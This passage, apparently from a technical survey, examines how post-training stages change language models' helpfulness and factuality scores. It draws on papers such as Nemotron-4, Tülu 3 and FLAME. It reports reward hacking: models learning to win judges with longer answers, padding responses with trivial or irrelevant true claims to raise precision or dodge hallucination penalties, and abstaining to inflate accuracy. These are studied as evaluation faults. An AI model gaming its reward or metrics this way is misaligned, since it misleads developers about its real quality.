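If the true difference were exactly at the 4.9-point threshold, the independent test would miss it about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference, the developer would need nearly 10,000 prompts per model, which is affordable with a model as judge but seldom with human judges.

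The last two rows of the table allow for variation between training runs, which extra test prompts can't reduce. The 2-point standard deviation is close to what Li measured for DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, although Li used only two runs. Li first found no variation because a fault in the distributed data loader had stopped the random seed from changing the order of the data, so the repeated runs were identical. Developers should check that two seeds produce different training losses before trusting an error bar based on several seeds.

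## Measuring what each stage adds to helpfulness

A statistically significant difference in scores may not reflect a difference in helpfulness. No single test measures helpfulness, so developers combine human comparisons, model judges and automatic checks, each of which can score an answer higher for reasons other than usefulness.

### People, model judges and automatic checks

Human comparison is the most direct measure of helpfulness. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an evaluation in which trained annotators rated three models' responses to each of 136 prompts on a six-point scale. NVIDIA's finished model won 28.2% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Preview, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 51.5%, with a standard error of up to 3 points, so the two models were about level. The annotators also judged separately whether each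 response was too long or too short, which NVIDIA found helped keep personal taste in length out of the quality ratings.

Such evaluations are slow to repeat after every stage, so published stage scores mostly come from model judges and automatic checks. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. On MT-Bench, the judge gives each answer in a short conversation a score out of ten, using reference answers for subjects such as mathematics. NVIDIA found that 13 of the 30 reference answers were wrong. Correcting them lowered scores by 0.8 points on average, more than twice the largest change from any of NVIDIA's own preference stages.

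IFEval tests exact instruction following with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The prompt-level score counts a response as correct only if it meets every constraint, and the "loose" version allows small formatting differences that the "strict" version does not. The program checks only the constraints. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-Cascade* that a badly written summary gets full marks as long as it stays under the word limit.

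### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much length alone can affect a judge. They ran GPT-4 Preview, which is also the benchmark's baseline, with three different prompts:

| Request added to the prompt | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 |
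| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3 | 51.6 |

All three runs used the same model. If the raw win rate rose from 50% to 64% after a training stage, a developer would probably credit the training, but a one-sentence request can have the same effect.

The length-controlled rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

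$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first difference, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The last term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The length-controlled rate is the average predicted probability over all 805 instructions with $\Delta$ set to zero.

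Suppose a model's answers are exactly as good as the baseline's, so the first and last terms are zero, and $\phi$ is 0.8. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then has a 65% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers that chance to 50%.

The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which suggests that preference training had taught some of them to win by writing longer answers.

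Length control is still only a partial correction. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for detail instead of brevity, its length-controlled score rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, or the regression may have removed too little of the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. A stage that makes nearly every answer long could therefore get an unreliable score. The regression also doesn't correct for any advantage from lists, headings or a confident tone.

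### Nemotron-4 340B and the RPO loss

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B in two supervised stages, first on code and then on general tasks, followed by DPO and three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). It developed RPO because DPO ignores how much better the preferred answer is, which can make the model unlearn good answers that were only slightly worse.

RPO uses the reward model's scores to set a target for each pair. Let $a=\beta m$, where $m$ is the DPO margin, and let $b=\eta(r_w-r_l)$ be the gap between the two scores, with a scaling factor $\eta$ that NVIDIA set to 1. Writing $p$ for $\sigma(b)$ and $q$ for $\sigma(a)$, the loss is

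$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This loss is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ is the probability that the chosen response wins, computed from the reward model, and $q$ is the corresponding probability computed from the policy. The loss is zero when $p = q$.

The weight on each pair's gradient is $p-q$. At the start of a round, when $a$ is zero, a pair with a reward gap of 3 has a weight of 0.45, and a pair with a gap of 0.5 has a weight of 0.12. DPO would give both a weight of 0.5, because it is the limiting case in which every gap is infinite. If the margin exceeds its target, the RPO weight turns negative and training narrows the margin. CoPG, Cohere's online loss, also sets a target margin, but penalises the squared distance from it.

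Each RPO round started from the previous checkpoint and used it as the reference. These are the scores after every stage:

| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval, prompt-level strict | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
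| HumanEval (coding) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

The next table gives each preference stage's gain, with its share of the total improvement since General SFT in brackets.

| Test | Total | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | +0.23 | −0.09 (−39%) | +0.31 (135%) | +0.10 (43%) | −0.09 (−39%) |
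| IFEval | +18.5 | +0.3 (2%) | +16.5 (89%) | +1.7 (9%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| GSM8K | +4.4 | +0.6 (14%) | +2.6 (59%) | +0.7 (16%) | +0.5 (11%) |
| HumanEval | +6.7 | +0.6 (9%) | +3.6 (54%) | −2.4 (−36%) | +4.9 (73%) |
| MMLU | +0.4 | +0.1 (25%) | +0.1 (25%) | +0.1 (25%) | +0.1 (25%) |

Shares are hard to interpret when the total improvement is small or a stage lowers the score, as on MT-Bench. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop in the second RPO round is four problems. The shares also depend on the starting point. If we counted from the Code SFT model, General SFT would account for 84% of the improvement on MT-Bench and 70% on GSM8K.

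The first RPO round added 16.5 points on IFEval, while DPO added 0.3. This gap doesn't show that RPO is the better loss, because NVIDIA also changed the data and reset the reference model between the two stages. DPO used 160,000 strictly filtered examples, and RPO used 300,000 less strictly filtered ones. NVIDIA reports no run of DPO on the RPO data.

The IFEval gain also came from a preference stage, without any reinforcement learning. When a program could check the answers, NVIDIA used the results to choose the preferred response in each pair. Training on these pairs with a preference loss could therefore improve exact instruction following.

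### Tülu 3's gains by skill

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) separate the two kinds of signal more clearly in *Tülu 3*. They trained Llama 3.1 models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewarded correct mathematics answers and responses that met exact constraints. The *RLHF Book* traces the name RLVR to their paper. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Where the total change is a gain, each stage's share of it is in brackets.

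| Skill and test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Change from DPO | Change from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | +21.1 (95%) | +1.0 (5%) |
| Exact instructions: IFEval, loose | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | +8.3 (86%) | +1.3 (14%) |
| Mathematics: MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +10.5 (86%) | +1.7 (14%) |
| Mathematics: GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | +8.1 (71%) | +3.3 (29%) |
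| Knowledge: MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | +2.8 (122%) | −0.5 (−22%) |
| Reasoning: BigBenchHard | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Coding: HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Safety: average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −5.9 | −1.7 |

A common view is that preference stages mainly improve judged quality and style, while verifiable rewards mainly improve mathematics and exact instruction following. Each stage's largest gains in the table fit this view. DPO's largest was in chat, and RLVR's three largest were in the skills it trained.

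But DPO contributed far more than RLVR to mathematics and exact instruction following. Its pool of about 425,000 prompts included some 85,000 with exact constraints and 35,000 in mathematics. Many of the constraints were of the 25 types that IFEval tests, so part of the IFEval gain may not carry over to other kinds of instruction.

The larger models show how unstable these contributions are. Each cell gives the change from DPO and then the change from RLVR.

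| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +21.1, +1.0 | +23.3, +0.2 | +19.4, +1.6 |
| IFEval | +8.3, +1.3 | +0.5, +0.6 | +2.6, +1.0 |
| MATH | +10.5, +1.7 | +8.6, +0.7 | −3.5, +7.4 |
| GSM8K | +8.1, +3.3 | +2.4, 0.0 | +0.6, +1.3 |
| Safety | −5.9, −1.7 | −5.4, −0.7 | −2.2, +1.2 |

DPO's large gain in chat and its loss in safety appear at every model size, but its effect on mathematics varies. DPO produced most of the MATH gain in the two smaller models but lowered the score of the largest, where RLVR more than made up the loss. RLVR's gains of 0.6 to 1.3 points on IFEval are within sampling error, since the benchmark has only 541 prompts. Its 3.3-point gain on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, is more likely to be real.

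### Why a stage's gain is not its causal contribution

Suppose a supervised model fails on 40% of prompts, and each of two later stages would fix half of the remaining failures. The first stage cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20%, and the second cuts it from 20% to 10%, so the first accounts for two thirds of the total reduction and the second for one third. If the developer swaps the stages, their shares swap too, even though each stage still fixes half of the remaining failures.

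Tülu 3's GSM8K results also show smaller gains when there is less left to improve. RLVR added 3.3 points to the 8B model's score but only 1.3 to the 405B model's, which was already 94.2%. As a share of the remaining errors, the two gains are about equal. RLVR removed 21% of the smaller model's errors and 22% of the larger model's, though it removed none of the 70B model's. Error reduction is a fairer measure when scores are near the maximum, but a stage's measured gain still depends on the order of the stages.

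An early stage can also make a later one more effective. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon and reports that reinforcement learning on instruction following gained more when it started from a model already trained on reasoning than when it started from the supervised model. In a table of gains by stage, that extra gain is counted entirely under the instruction-following stage.

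Lambert and colleagues give scores only for DPO followed by RLVR. To divide the credit between the two stages, they would also need to run RLVR directly on the supervised model and then DPO on the result. In the invented example, averaging each stage's gain over the two orders would give each stage 15 points. A developer deciding whether to keep a stage only needs to compare the full schedule with the same schedule without that stage.

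### Nemotron-Cascade, with RLHF first

Wang and colleagues ran their stages in a different order and published a full set of scores after each one. They started with RLHF, using GRPO and a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and followed it with reinforcement learning on exact instructions (IF-RL), mathematics, coding and software engineering. These are the changes for an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning:

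| Test | After SFT | RLHF | IF-RL | Maths | Coding | Software | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (judged quality) | 70.0 | +20.1 | −2.1 | −1.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | 87.9 |
| IFEval, strict | 70.8 | −20.7 | +40.3 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −0.5 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | +2.2 | +0.2 | +6.7 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 56.7 | +10.5 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 | 71.1 |
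| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 26.1 | +2.1 | +0.1 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +5.6 | 37.2 |

Most of these results fit the usual view. RLHF produced the whole gain in judged quality, the mathematics stage produced most of the gain in mathematics, and IF-RL produced the gain on IFEval. Two other models in the report, a reasoning-only 8B and a 14B, showed broadly the same pattern.

Coding is an exception, because RLHF produced 73% of the LiveCodeBench gain, more than twice as much as the coding stage, even though Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the RLHF data. They explain that RLHF made the model less repetitive and wordy, so it used its limited number of reasoning tokens better. Training encouraged shorter responses by limiting them to 12,000 tokens and usually giving unfinished ones low rewards. A stage that improves how a model writes can therefore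 also improve its score on a test with a single correct answer.

IF-RL raised the IFEval score by 40.3 points, but about half of that gain only recovered what the model had lost during RLHF. The gain over the supervised model was 19.6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier loss partly to the reward model, which gave higher scores to qualities that can conflict with strict constraints.

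IF-RL also reduced helpfulness. In early experiments, rewarding only compliance with the constraints lowered the judged quality of responses. For the reasoning-only models, Wang and colleagues therefore gave no reward to a response that broke a constraint, and gave any other response a reward of 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1 based on the reward model's score. Arena-Hard scores still fell by about 3 points. The team also tried running IF-RL before RLHF and reports "much worse results", without figures.

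Part of a gain in judged quality may come from style. When Wang and colleagues trained versions of a model against reward models of different sizes, the Arena-Hard scores of those trained with smaller reward models fell more once the scoring adjusted for style. A developer who reports a large Arena-Hard gain should also give the style-adjusted score.

### Rufus-Air, with RLHF last

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a verifiable one and they wanted to limit training on it. They used GRPO with an open reward model and a penalty for long answers. The win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests they monitored changed by no more than 1.3 points. RLHF again improved judged quality, but without the side effects on other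 skills that Wang and colleagues saw. The two studies also used different models and reward models, so the order of the stages may not explain the difference.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Chang and colleagues tried one set that made coding and instruction following noticeably worse, and another that harmed scientific reasoning. They also tracked the reward model's score on Arena-Hard v2 prompts during training, so the benchmark may have influenced their choices and inflated the final result. Even after RLHF, the creative writing score was below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, which the base model's developers post-trained themselves.

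The instruction-following stage came much earlier. It raised scores by 4.0 points on IFEval, 14.0 on IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints, and 24.7 on Multi-challenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a conversation. Its reward came from a language model applying a rubric, so these skills can improve without a verifiable reward.

For most stages, Chang and colleagues list scores only on the tests that the stage was meant to improve, which leaves some later changes unexplained. Training on coding tasks with tools raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model was back at 65.6%. Chang and colleagues did not run the test after the next stage, so they can't tell whether that stage or RLHF caused the loss. The Multi-challenge score rose by another 10 points between the instruction-following stage and the finished model, but this gain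 can't be attributed to a particular stage either. Running every test after every stage, as Wang and colleagues did, would have shown at which stages both scores changed.

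## Measuring what each stage does to factuality

A model's answers can become less accurate even as a judge comes to prefer them, so a developer who tracks only helpfulness can mistake a loss of factuality for progress. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared QwQ 32B, an open model trained to reason at length, with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time, but web searches supported 38% of QwQ's claims and 51% of Qwen 2.5's.

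### Precision, detail, misconceptions and abstention

Evaluators usually measure the factuality of a long answer by having a language model split it into separate claims and check each one against evidence. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, and VeriScore uses web search results. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. It does not measure how much the answer covers, so developers also count the supported claims and call this number the level of detail.

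Suppose a model's typical answer has 20 claims at 90% precision before a stage and 40 claims at 85% precision after it. Some evaluators combine precision and detail in a single score, F1@K. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$,

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\Big(1,\frac{S}{K}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{F1@}K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of true claims that counts as a complete answer.

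| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 18 | 34 |
| False claims | 2 | 6 |
| Precision (%) | 90 | 85 |
| F1@10 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| F1@20 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| F1@100 | 30.0 | 48.6 |

The later answer has almost twice as many true claims and three times as many false ones. The earlier answer scores better on F1@10 but worse on the other two measures. Ideally, recall would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it. Nobody has a full list of those facts for an open question, so evaluators choose a value of $K$ instead. Chen and colleagues consider that choice too arbitrary and report the number of supported claims.

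TruthfulQA instead tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. One of its 817 questions is whether the people alive today outnumber everyone who has died. A model can avoid such errors and still invent details of a minor actor's career.

A model can also decline to answer. Suppose it answers all of 100 short questions and gets 20 right. After training, it attempts only 30 and gets 15 right. Its overall accuracy has fallen from 20% to 15%, but its accuracy on attempted questions has risen from 20% to 50%, and it gives 15 wrong answers instead of 80. Without both accuracy figures, a reader can't tell whether the model learned more or just answered fewer questions.

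Declining at the right moments depends on calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at other levels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes KnowRL, a method whose correctness reward is 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $3p-1$ from answering, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when $p$ is above two thirds. An overconfident model will answer too often even under this reward.

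### Why ordinary preference data can harm factuality

Checking facts takes more time than most judges spend. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for a single biography. Annotators who compare answers quickly have to rely on other cues. In experiments reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness also affected which errors they marked. A policy trained on such labels learns to sound assertive whether or not its answers are correct.

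Judges also tend to reward detail. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and then ran DPO on pairs that the model had labelled for helpfulness. The DPO stage raised the average number of supported claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6 and the number of false claims from 26.8 to 35.0, and precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%. On fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval, precision rose by 3 points, but the number of false claims still grew.

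*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports similar harm in newer models. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B and from 9.8% to 14.2% in Gemma-2-2B. A version of DPO with an extra margin for factuality cut Llama-3-8B's rate from 29.0% to 15.4%. The preference labels therefore seem to cause more of the damage than DPO itself.

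Supervised training can also do harm when the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know, because the model learns to state things without knowing them. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of such examples in question-answering data. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate grew linearly as it learned them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises related work reporting that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it saw for unfamiliar training examples.

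Lin and colleagues found the same problem in supervised training and DPO. They used Llama 2 7B to write biographies, with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages, and trained it on those biographies. At test time, the trained models had no passages to consult.

| Model or training | Precision (%) | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
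| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by precision | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with passages to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Models trained on the more accurate text were less accurate themselves, and the effect was far worse in DPO. They may have learned to produce the names and dates typical of retrieved text without knowing the right ones. This limits the earlier finding that outside demonstrations can teach a model new behaviour. The research agents in that work could look facts up, whereas these models had to answer from memory.

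### Truthfulness after supervised training, PPO and DPO

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured TruthfulQA accuracy before training, after supervised training, and after PPO or DPO. They trained Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B and Llama 7B on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. The supervised stage used the chosen responses. PPO and DPO then started separately from the same supervised checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't test a D-R or R-D schedule. The reward model for PPO ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

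At each point, the model was given a question with four or five possible answers and had to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both methods. This is probably a relative fall, for instance from 40% to 30%. The 31% improvement reported on a test of ethics is clearly relative, since the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%.

The supervised stage caused most of the fall in accuracy. Li and colleagues reported each model's scores only in charts, so the exact share due to PPO or DPO is unclear. They also estimated how much individual training examples contributed to the changes. For the supervised stage of the largest Pythia model, a few examples accounted for most of the estimated effect on truthfulness. Filtering the data might therefore help, but they did not test this by retraining a model without those examples.

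Some of the loss could come from the format of the test, because an answer fails if the model doesn't repeat one of the options. The researchers report that the untrained models did this 92% to 100% of the time, but they don't give a figure for the trained models. The models are also small and old by current standards.

The result also does not show that supervised training is always the stage that harms factuality. In the Olmo 3 scores given earlier, DPO raised factual recall on PopQA, and reinforcement learning then lowered it below its level after supervised training.

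TruthfulQA scores can move in opposite directions after the same training stage, depending on the metric. Lin and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE to compare the wording of their models' free-form answers with reference answers. After ordinary DPO, the BLEU score fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while the ROUGE score rose from 0.20 to 0.54. Lin and colleagues suggest that the scores diverged because the answers were longer after DPO.

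### DPO with factuality labels

Tian and colleagues kept the ordinary DPO loss but changed the preference labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 models to write biographies and answer medical questions. For each prompt, they sampled several responses, scored their truthfulness and paired every response with every other, marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies per person gave up to 45 pairs, or about 13,000 for the 296 people in the training set.

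They tried two kinds of label. The first was the FActScore precision of the whole response. The second needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 16 of the 20 answers to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" are "cello", the score is 0.8. As they describe it, the score would still be 0.8 if the response had claimed that he plays the flute. The score therefore measures how consistently Llama 1 answers the question, which is only an indirect sign that the claim is true.

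The table shows average results for Llama 2. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own RLHF model.

| Training | True claims, biographies | False claims, biographies | Precision (%) | True claims, medical | False claims, medical | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on FActScore labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3 |
| SFT, then DPO on confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4 |
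| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat, then DPO on FActScore labels | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 68.2 |

DPO on FActScore labels cut the number of false claims and added true ones on both tasks. DPO on the confidence labels also cut false claims, but it slightly reduced the number of true ones.

The last two rows are a sequential schedule, with a factuality stage after RLHF. The extra stage removed more than a third of the false claims in biographies without shortening them. It made little difference to the medical answers. (The counts in the last row imply a medical precision of 64.1%, so the published 68.2% may be a misprint.)

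Tian and colleagues used FActScore for both the labels and the evaluation, so they also asked people to check the Llama 1 models. In biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as measured with FActScore. For medical answers, it rose by 18 points, compared with 27 points on FActScore, which suggests that some of the measured gain on that task was not real.

"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" did not test general helpfulness, though it did check that medical claims were relevant. GPT-4 rated the factuality-trained model as less conversational in 78% of a small sample of Llama 1 answers. Lin and colleagues later ran a similar factuality-only DPO stage on Llama 2 70B, and the resulting model won only 40.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with a model trained by ordinary DPO.

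### FLAME's changes to both stages

FLAME tries to avoid that loss by applying factuality training only to instructions that need factual knowledge. Lin and colleagues first had the model separate these instructions, such as a request for a history of coffee, from the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. About a third of the 3,200 instructions in their supervised data were factual.

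For these, they replaced the human answers with the pretrained model's own, so that the supervised stage taught no unfamiliar facts. For the DPO stage, they kept about 18,600 pairs labelled for helpfulness and added 4,200 labelled for factual precision. They dropped any factuality pair whose responses differed by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale. They used the ordinary DPO loss.

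They also tested each change separately. The first three rows show precision, and the last shows the win rate against the standard schedule, without controlling for length.

| Test | Standard SFT and DPO | SFT changed | DPO changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (%) | 42.3 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| Factual AlpacaEval instructions (%) | 41.6 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| FAVA, mixed factual questions (%) | 52.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
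| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 51.2 |

This kind of design is needed to credit each stage fairly. Changing the supervised stage helped more than changing the DPO stage on biographies, but less on the other two tests. Neither change had a clear effect on the win rate.

The factual version of supervised training alone reached 49.5% precision on biographies. The later DPO stage lowered this by 1.6 points but added detail and greatly raised the win rate. The pretrained model, given a few example biographies, had scored 53.1% with shorter answers. FLAME therefore reduced the loss of factuality from post-training on this task but did not eliminate it.

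The model also learned to abstain partially. When asked about a little-known actress, it gave a short biography, while the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed one with many errors.

The factuality labels were noisy. Lin and colleagues used their checker to rank responses by number of errors, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with one based on human annotations. Better labels might have produced larger gains.

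### Offline and online training for factuality

Chen and colleagues compared offline DPO with online GRPO. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wrote 7,000 synthetic fact-seeking prompts, 3,000 for supervised training and 4,000 for the later stage. For the supervised stage, they sampled ten reasoned answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest VeriScore precision.

The DPO pairs also came from ten samples per prompt. Chen and colleagues took the pair with the largest gap in precision, if the gap exceeded 10 percentage points and their lengths differed by no more than 10%. Without the length rule, the more precise response would often be the shorter one, and DPO would train the model to write shorter responses.

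For GRPO, they sampled four responses per prompt and used the reward

$$\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the number of true claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. A response whose only claim is true gets 0.5, and a response with 20 claims, all true, gets 0.95, so the term already discourages very short answers. The second term rewards detail more directly. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the response to the original model's answer, which helps prevent irrelevant answers. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by naming his profession, immigration attorney, and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

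Online training needs a score for every new response. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's scoring time from about two minutes to under five seconds, but the checker still occupied 32 GPUs.

These are averages over six tests. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
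| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO for all three, small detail weight | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO for all three, large detail weight | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

DPO and the main GRPO model, which was trained for precision and relevance, have almost the same precision, but GRPO's win rate is 16.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues credit both online training and the fuller reward, and we can use the table to roughly separate the two effects. When GRPO was trained for precision alone, as DPO was, its win rate was 5.7 points higher than DPO's. Adding the relevance term accounted for the other 10.9 points. A developer could probably recover part of that second gain offline by filtering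 DPO pairs for relevance, much as FLAME filters them for helpfulness.

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. Because its reward covered precision and detail but not relevance, it learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Judged only on precision and claim count, it would have looked like the best model in the table.

### An independent reproduction

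In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported that they could not fully reproduce any of the five factuality methods they tested, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' GRPO method.

FLAME's 70-billion-parameter models were retrained with open reward models because the original ones were unavailable. Precision on biographies reached 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. But the model won only 37.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the model trained on the standard schedule, compared with the 51.2% that Lin and colleagues reported. The substitute reward models and a different judge may explain some of the gap. Still, the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness now looks much less secure than the claim that it improves precision.

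The researchers trained with the GRPO method for 400 steps, a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but the number of supported claims fell. They acknowledge that such a short run can't refute the published gain of 23 points.

They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models in the same way. No method significantly improved on the original model, except in two of the long-answer results, and offline and online methods performed similarly. The GRPO model lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, so training for precision in long answers can coincide with worse performance on questions about misconceptions. Because the adapters were small and the run was shortened, this comparison provides limited evidence about full-scale training.

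FActScore and VeriScore credit supported claims even if they are irrelevant to the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. Changing the evidence source, $K$ or the judge affected the scores more than any training method did.

Abstention caused a similar problem. The published KnowRL model improved from 2.0 to 5.7 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but it declined to answer most of them, and the metric leaves out refusals.

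### Newer rewards and the faults they target

Much recent work tries to design a reward that a model can't satisfy by writing less, writing more or changing the subject. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes how a model can evade a penalty on its hallucination rate by padding its answers. An answer with 4 false claims out of 20 has a rate of 20%. Adding 20 true but trivial claims halves the rate without correcting any of the false ones. Baichuan's developers made the factuality penalty depend on how well the model performs the medical task.

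A binary reward removes the benefit of padding. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 if the retrieved evidence reveals no error in the response and 0 otherwise. Both answers in the opening example would get 0. The drawback is a strong incentive to be brief. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being free of errors, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. The method relies on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model's correct answers.

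Rubrics address brevity more directly. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a reward based on a question-specific list of the information a good answer should cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines a checklist of facts with a reward model for truthfulness, which avoids web searches during training.

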